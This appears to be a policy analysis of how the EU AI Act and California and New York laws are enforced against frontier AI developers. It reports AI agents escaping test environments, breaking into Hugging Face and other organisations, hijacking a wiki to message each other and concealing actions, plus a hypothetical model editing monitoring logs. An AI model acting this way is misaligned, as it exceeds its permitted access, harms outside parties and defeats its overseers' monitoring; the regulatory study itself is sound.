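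These rules protect companies whose secrets end up in the file, such as a rival developer that supplied test results for comparison, but they also mean that the engineers who know the model best may be unable to check all the evidence against the company. The outside experts have only one week to ask for a version that the company is allowed to read. Access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, though the Commission may use them if it needs them to prove an infringement.

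The Commission has five years from the day of an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, for example because a company leaves a required safeguard switched off, the five years begin when it stops. The five years restart whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting documents or inviting the company to a structured dialogue.

Suppose a company sends the Commission a misleading answer in March 2027. The Commission has until March 2032 to fine it. If officials request more documents in February 2030, the deadline moves to February 2035. Opening proceedings in 2034 would move it again, but the Commission must act within ten years of the original answer, by March 2037. Only time spent on a related case before the EU's Court of Justice can extend this ten-year limit.

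Much of the evidence should still exist late in this period because the Code requires records to be kept for ten years. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

### Grounds for fines and their ceiling

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 101*:

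- breaks the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- fails to comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. In setting the fine, the Commission considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

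Christoph, writing in the legal publication Lawfare in May 2026, gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that fail to answer an information request or refuse access to a model. This conflicts with Article 101, which sets one ceiling for all four grounds. The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the two ceilings separately.

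Because the maximum fine for hiding evidence is the same as for the underlying breach, a company has less to gain from withholding documents, and it could face fines for both. If the maximum for hiding evidence were only a third as high, a company that expected a large fine for the breach might prefer to withhold the documents.

None of the grounds for a fine mentions safety frameworks. To fine a company for departing from its framework, the Commission would have to show that the departure also broke the Act, most likely Article 55. Suppose a company promised two rounds of outside testing but ran only one, which was thorough and found nothing worrying. The company could argue that it had still met Article 55 despite breaking its framework. In California and New York, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

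The first ground may also cover procedural duties. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that the Commission could fine a company for failing to notify it of a model above the computing threshold or failing to cooperate.

### No approval before release and no searches

A company can release a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission could stop a launch with an interim order, but officials would need to find out about the problem in time, from documents they already had or from someone who warned them.

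It is less clear whether officials can enter a company's offices, because a new law gives the AI Office this power for a different task. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that companies build on their own models. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the part that generates its answers. When supervising these systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

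The Omnibus did not add these powers to the articles on models. The AI Office therefore has stronger investigative powers over a company's chatbot than over the safety of the model inside it:

| | Duties concerning models | Duties concerning a company's own AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Enter offices in the EU | No express power | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | No express power | Yes |
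| Order a company to preserve data and documents | No express power | Yes |
| Charge daily penalties until a company complies | Unclear | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Separate ground for fining a company that breaks a binding commitment | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether the Commission can impose daily penalties on AI model providers. Article 101 mentions these penalties when it explains how to set the amount, but it lists only fines among the Commission's powers. The Implementing Regulation also mentions daily penalties in its time limits. Without them, a company that refused an information request would risk a fine but would not owe more for each day of delay.

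The AI Office may be able to inspect a company because of its chatbot and use what it finds in a case about the underlying model. The Omnibus allows it to use information from these investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act covers models as well as systems. However, officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection. If they announced a check on the chatbot and then searched for evidence that managers had ignored a biology test, the company would have good grounds to complain to the Court of Justice. Officials also cannot use this power outside the EU, for example to enter a laboratory in California.

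The Commission cannot carry out on-site inspections to check compliance with safety frameworks. It can examine the model closely, but it has to ask the company for everything else.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest companies. Their duties began in August 2023. Within months, according to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others followed. None of these led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the cases still made platforms take the law more seriously, though he gives no examples of what they changed. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, about two years after that case opened. The AI Office may well be slower, since the team behind the platform cases was larger and had experience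 from competition law. Even at the same pace, a developer would probably have replaced a model before the Commission could fine the developer for releasing it unsafely. Interim orders and binding commitments are therefore likely to do more than fines to reduce the risks of a model already in use.

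## The EU's first information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission first used its power to request information in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into outside organisations. The Commission's later questions about the break-ins may lead to formal proceedings, and perhaps to a court ruling on whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing.

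### The incidents

OpenAI said in July that its models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic said its models had "gained unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

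The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, studied the OpenAI case. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do.

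The AI Office could investigate poor cybersecurity using ordinary records, such as those showing how a company isolated its test environment and who checked it. The panel's other worry is harder to investigate, because a company could follow every containment rule in its safety framework and still train a model that looks for ways around those rules.

Other cases came to light over the following weeks. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

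OpenAI filed a report about a German-language wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used for two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. It is also unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, because they depend on the harm caused, and nobody has shown that the agents caused any.

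### Two rounds of requests

Reports give different dates for the Commission's requests, apparently because there were two rounds:

| | Wider round | Requests about the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Late August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Recipients | More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, which the Commission has not named | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subjects | Security, external evaluation and monitoring of use; also transparency and copyright | Escapes from test environments, effects in the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards |

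*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the wider round of requests on 26 August, and the Commission confirmed it on 1 September. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received the security questions in that round. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

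The confusion about dates comes mostly from a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin on 14 October. She said the AI Office had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) connected this with the break-ins and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Virkkunen named no companies in the speech. Her three topics also match those of the August round.

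On 25 November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that the EU's scientific panel had contributed questions to the requests about the incidents since its special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office must therefore have sent at least some of these questions after that date. If Euronews was right that requests had gone out by 14 October, the AI Office either sent the requests within days of the meeting or added the panel's questions later.

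Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Euronews, and then sent formal requests. A misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine.

The Commission asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result. The first question may be the most useful, because outsiders have already uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not made public, so a company that leaves one out of its answer risks being contradicted later. Members of the scientific panel are concerned that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

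The published questions cover less of what the AI Office would need to check whether a company followed its safety framework. A company can describe its new safeguards without saying whether it followed the old ones. To find out, officials would have to compare the framework in force at the time with records of how the company ran the tests. The Commission has published only a summary of its questions, so officials may have asked for those records.

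On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so the Commission has not yet found that either company broke the Act. By October, a legal nonprofit in the United States had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny. California filed a separate suit on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

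### The argument that testing is exempt

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, thinks the Act does not cover these incidents. He told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". His argument has three premises:

1. The Act does not apply to testing a model before it goes on the market.
2. The companies were testing models that were not yet on the market.
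3. A model's escape from a test does not put it on the market.

The first premise comes almost directly from the law. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used in research, development or prototyping before release.

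Whether the second premise holds depends on the model. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. If a model already on sale was involved in any of the incidents, the exemption would not cover it, even if the company was only testing it at the time.

The Commission's guidelines could also weaken this premise. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training on huge amounts of data, and includes versions the company later develops from that run. Suppose a company trains a model, sells one version as a chatbot and keeps a more capable version for research. The Commission could argue that the research version belongs to a model already on the market. It would need to know which pre-training run each version came from, and it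 can request that information.

The Commission has another way to challenge the second premise. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The guidelines support this if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A test of a model's hacking ability is probably not essential to any product. The Commission would have a better chance of showing that a break-in affected people's rights, for example by exposing their personal data.

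Scannell's third premise, as he told Euronews, is that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's definitions support him. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers has not supplied it to their owner.

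An unnamed Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

Article 2(8) offers some support for this view, because its exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well, because a trial is something a company does deliberately, such as trying out an AI medical assistant in a real clinic.

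### The argument from risk assessment

The Commission could instead focus on what the companies did before the escapes. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This argument starts from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The duty expressly covers risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. If providers must assess risks from development, a provider that did not consider whether its model could escape a test may have broken the Act before the model attacked anyone.

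The Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of pre-training until retirement. Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks during "development that occurs before and after" release. The Code requires them to assess risks including loss of control.

Scannell could reply that Article 55 defines the duties, while Article 2 determines when the Act applies. The two articles are consistent if the duty to assess development risks covers only models that reach the market. A company would then have to assess the risks of developing a chatbot it releases, but not those of developing a research model it never releases. Signing the Code does not change this, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

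Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, rejects such a broad exemption. He told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

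The risk-assessment argument looks stronger than the argument that an escape brings a model under the Act. It has a basis in the text of Article 55, and it explains what the company did wrong. If the Act applied only from the moment of escape, it would be hard to say that the company had broken a duty to prevent the escape, rather than only later duties such as reporting the incident. But the exemption is still a serious obstacle for a research model with no released version. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which would make the final decision.

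Timing may also make it harder for the Commission to impose fines. The companies disclosed the incidents in July, when their duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine them. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a failure had continued into August or that a company had given misleading answers in October. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with Virkkunen, mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that ceiling applies to banned uses of AI, not to providers of general-purpose models.

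The requests are easier to defend than a fine would be. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU, so the Commission can ask them for information it needs to assess whether they comply. It also cannot decide whether the exemption applies until it knows which models were involved and how the companies were using them.

### What the dispute means for models used only inside a company

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and some models never leave the company. The possible readings of the Act would give the AI Office very different powers over these models:

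| Reading of the Act | Internal model that stays contained | Internal model that escapes and affects the EU |
|---|---|---|
| All testing before release is exempt | No duties | No duties |
| An escape ends the exemption | No duties | Duties begin at the escape |
| The duty to assess risk covers development | The company must assess and reduce the model's risks | A poor assessment before the escape can be a breach |
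| Internal use can count as placing on the market | All the duties, if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights | The same, and the effects of the escape may help show that people's rights were affected |

If Scannell's reading prevails, the AI Office could supervise an unreleased model only with the developer's cooperation. A company might promise in its safety framework to run dangerous tests in strict isolation, but the Commission could not fine it for breaking that promise with a model it never sold. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need an update if the exemption were that broad.

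The unnamed official's reading would allow the AI Office to act after an escape, but not to check a company's containment beforehand. This reading could also discourage a company from closely investigating where its agents had been, since evidence of an effect in the EU would bring the model under the Act.

Under the risk-assessment reading, the AI Office could ask, before anything goes wrong, how a company isolates its test environments, and fine it if its risk assessment was poor. Officials would still have to request most of this information, because a company does not owe a Model Report for an internal model. If internal use instead counted as placing a model on the market, the company would owe the report when that use began. This would give the AI Office far more information about unreleased models, but developers would need a clear rule for telling an experiment from internal use that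 requires a report.

Even if the Commission won, some of its powers would be of little use against internal models. Article 93 lets it request that a company restrict a model from the European market, contrary to what Scannell told MLex, but that has little effect if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and is now using a different one. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such a limit could also apply to the next model.

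## California's SB 53 and the agencies that enforce it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to assess and manage the risks of models they use only internally, and defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The law thus avoids a problem in the EU, where the European Commission may have to win a court case to establish that its rules cover models a company has not released. But California has few ways to check what developers tell it about their internal models, or about any others.

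### What developers publish and what they send to the state

| Document | Deadline | Where it goes | Must an official review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer reviews it at least once a year | Company website | No |
| Changed framework, with reasons | 30 days after a material change | Company website | No |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Company website | No |
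| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES, in confidence | Yes |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police | The Act does not specify |

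Developers do not have to send Cal OES their frameworks or transparency reports. Officials can read the versions on companies' websites, with the same redactions the public sees. A company may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years.

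The transparency report contains basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

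Anyone can check the report for obvious breaches. If a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, and its report on the latest model mentions no outside testers, it has probably broken that promise. But if the biologists had only two days to test the model, the company could truthfully report that outsiders were involved without mentioning how little time they had. The EU's Model Report would contain the test tasks, the scoring method and samples of the model's answers, while California requires only summaries.

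Cal OES learns even less about internal models. The Act does not specify what a summary of internal risks must contain, and the developer can replace the three-month schedule with its own by notifying Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the new schedule.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
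- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if even one person is injured as a result. If nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft, even if a hostile government has a copy of the model. The EU's Code would require the developer to report the same theft within five days.

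The amount of harm the second category requires is less clear. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon that injured three people, far fewer than the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer could argue that the catastrophe had not materialised. The state could reply that the risk was catastrophic and that harm resulted from it.

Only the fourth category covers incidents that have not yet harmed anyone. For example, a model that a company uses to write its software might secretly edit the logs that staff use to monitor it. The company would have to report this only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

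OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A break-in at another company is unlikely to injure anyone, and under these definitions it would have to do enormous damage to count as a catastrophe. Otherwise, it must be reported only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

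A developer's report on a qualifying incident must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Act allows the developer to amend its report when it learns more, but does not require amendments or a final report on the cause. The 24-hour warning can go to any suitable authority, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent incidents.

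### What happens after a report arrives

Cal OES normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The page does not list the number of reports received, so it is hard to tell how much developers used the portal in 2026.

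Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The Act does not specify what a review involves. Cal OES does not have to reply, investigate or tell the Attorney General, even if a report suggests that the developer did not follow its framework. It may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

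Cal OES must set up a way to receive summaries of internal risks and restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know", but the Act does not require anyone to review them. The summaries are also missing from the list of documents that Cal OES may pass on. Cal OES could reasonably decide that lawyers for the Attorney General, the only office that can sue, need to know about a suspicious summary, but a developer might object that the Act does not allow Cal OES to share it.

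Journalists and researchers cannot obtain either kind of document under the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state records. The Legislature exempted these documents because publishing them could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. That justifies withholding the details of an unrepaired security hole, but the exemption covers whole reports and has no end date, so outsiders cannot compare what a company told the state with what it told the public, even years later.

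From 1 January 2027, the Act requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* expects Cal OES to release these incident summaries. So few companies train models this large that Cal OES may have to leave out most details to keep a company anonymous. The report also does not have to cover the summaries of internal risks.

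The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on warnings from companies' employees, whom the Act protects from retaliation.

### Who can punish a developer

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, by suing in court. Cal OES cannot fine anyone, and members of the public cannot sue for the penalties themselves. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document that meets the Act's requirements
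- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework
- breaks the false-statement rule, for example by misleading the public about its compliance

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so if a company skipped a promised test for five models, the Attorney General could argue that it had committed five violations.

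Even then, the penalties would be small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $600 million, equal to 600 maximum penalties in California. A company that would lose weeks of sales by waiting for a safety test might find it cheaper to break its framework. A lawsuit could still deter it by damaging its reputation and forcing it to hand over internal records.

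Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under the Act for neglecting their own, lighter duties, because the section on penalties names only large developers.

The Attorney General can also use other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing legal duties in place. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

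### What the state can demand

SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a company, test its model or demand an unredacted framework. Cal OES also cannot require a developer to answer follow-up questions about an incident.

The agencies also cannot fill these gaps by writing detailed rules. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. The final Act gives no agency the power to add such standards. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, and the Legislature decides whether to make them.

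Under the Act, Cal OES can adopt regulations only to designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules instead would violate California's law if it broke them. But the federal rules would not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES could receive fewer reports.

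The Attorney General has stronger powers under general state law. California's Government Code allows the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, to subpoena documents and testimony when they investigate matters within their jurisdiction. They do not have to prove a violation first, but if a company refuses to comply, they have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. If the Attorney General sues, the state can also demand evidence through the normal court process.

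If a company is suspected of violating its framework, the Attorney General could use these powers to subpoena the text the company redacted from the published version, which it must keep for five years. Investigators could also ask for test results and for messages about the decision to release a model, and question the managers who made that decision.

SB 53 does not require developers to keep their test records, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years. A subpoena for documents is also a poor substitute for the European Commission's power to test a model. If a company ran a weak test and recorded it honestly, investigators would need experts to notice the weakness and might need access to the model to prove it.

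The Attorney General also needs a reason to open an investigation. In the EU, signatories send officials a Model Report for every new model they release above the threshold, and the AI Office monitors compliance. In California, no agency has a duty to compare a company's transparency report with its framework, so an investigation will probably start with a tip, a news story or an incident.

### Is disclosure enough?

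Supporters of SB 53 think a disclosure law suits a technology that changes quickly. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. Reason Foundation adds that the law leaves companies free to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says disclosure turns voluntary promises into commitments the state can enforce and provides information for later policy.

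A company that writes its own safety framework can update its tests as its models improve, and the public can see whether it weakens them. If California had instead written a detailed list of required tests in 2025, some of them would probably already be too easy for current models.

Critics object that nobody has to check whether the disclosures are true. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this argument in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) and warns that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

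*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law very differently. It says the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices but "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, so this view may influence the agency's work.

The text of the Act mostly supports the critics. The Attorney General can verify a company's claims in a particular case, but the Act does not assign anyone to do so routinely or provide the technical access this would often require. Ziosi and colleagues themselves think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

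The Hugging Face attack also weakens the supporters' case. If the law is meant to collect evidence of real risks before the state writes stricter rules, the state should hear about incidents like this one. The attack was the kind of demonstrated risk that Reason Foundation wants policy to respond to, yet the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. California could fix this by requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents, while keeping its disclosure approach.

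SB 53 is limited partly because it was a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and be able to shut down their models. Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Pho reports that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

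### Changes passed and proposed in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

Newsom signed two related bills that year. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. But neither law requires developers to use these auditors (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026).

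On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to have outsiders verify safety frameworks and to make companies report incidents like the recent hacks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) gives more details.

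| | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
| Verification | No agency or auditor has to check compliance | Independent auditors, licensed by the state, must test models during training, development and deployment |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, and report more kinds of incident |
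| Emergency shutdown | No state power | The state can order a shutdown if a company fails to contain a dangerous model |
| AI that develops more powerful AI | Frameworks must cover the risks of internal use | Companies disclose how much computing power they use for this, and the state can limit it |

Mandatory audits would answer the critics' main objection if the auditors were independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. One of the recommendations is therefore that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. An auditor who criticised one company would then have less reason to fear losing work.

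State minimum standards would be an even bigger change. SB 53 mainly lets the state punish a company for breaking its own rules, but with minimum standards the state could also act against a company whose rules were too weak.

The Legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Voters could in principle also create a regulator by ballot initiative. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed initiative for a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

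## False statements and broken promises as grounds for penalties in state law

California and New York require each large frontier AI developer to write its own safety standard, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks that standard or misleads people about it. A developer that promises a laboratory trial before every release can therefore break the law by skipping one, even though a competitor that never made that promise may skip it.

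### The wording of the two laws

California's rules are in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, repeats most of them word for word:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to comply | A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | The same |
| Detail | The framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | It "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them |
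| Statements about risk | No "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, or about how it manages that risk | The same |
| Statements about compliance | No such statement by a large developer about its "implementation of, or compliance with" its framework | The same |
| Exception | Statements "made in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances" | The same |

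New York and California require different levels of detail in frameworks, and the difference could matter, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law-firm alert, describes the requirements as identical. California lawmakers changed the required level of detail in late amendments, and three industry groups thanked them for it, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York's Attorney General could argue that a very general framework does not meet the law at all, which would be harder to argue in California.

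To prove a breach of the duty to comply, the state must show what the framework required and that the developer did not do it. It does not have to show that anyone was hurt or misled, or that the developer meant to break its promise. The good-faith exception does not apply to this duty. The industry groups asked for 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. California's penalty clause, section 22757.15, includes neither provision, though the size of a penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

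It can still be hard to tell what a framework required. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". Companies wrote the first frameworks as policy documents, and the verbs vary a lot. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers reword their frameworks, ranks "must", "will" and plain descriptions of current practice ("we test every model") as strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider". A court might well read them the same way, and a developer that says it "may" consult outside experts can hardly break that promise by not consulting them.

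The duty to comply also covers only the document that a developer uses as its legal framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, states that it is the company's California framework. The older Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. Anthropic separates its legal and voluntary documents similarly. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it would probably not breach the duty to comply. But if it told the public that it had kept the promise, it could break the false-statement rule, which covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

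### What the state must show under the false-statement rule

First, the developer must have made a statement. The rule could cover a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. When a watchdog alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. The rule probably covers such a reply. A company is not punished under the rule for declining to comment, so lawyers have a reason to tell staff to talk less about risk. However, a large developer must still publish a framework and a transparency report for each new model.

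The statement must also concern catastrophic risk from the developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would normally fall outside the rule, however serious it was.

A statement can be misleading even if every word is true. If a company writes that "outside experts examined the model for biological risks" when the experts had access for only two hours, most readers would imagine a more thorough examination than the one that took place.

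The false or misleading part must be material, but neither law defines "material". In consumer and securities law, a claim is generally material if it would matter to a reasonable customer or investor, and courts might adapt that test. But the people at risk from a biological weapon are mostly neither customers nor investors, so a court would have to decide whose judgement counts. A false claim that a model passed its last biology test before release would almost certainly be material, while a wrong date in a footnote probably would not.

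The exception protects a statement only if the speaker made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If an executive sincerely believes that a model is safe but has not looked at the test results, the statement may not count as reasonable. A plausible claim that the executive believes is false is not made in good faith. California lawmakers added the exception to answer opponents of the bill, according to the Assembly analysis. Neither law specifies who must prove good faith. Courts often put that burden on the party relying on an exception, which here would be the developer.

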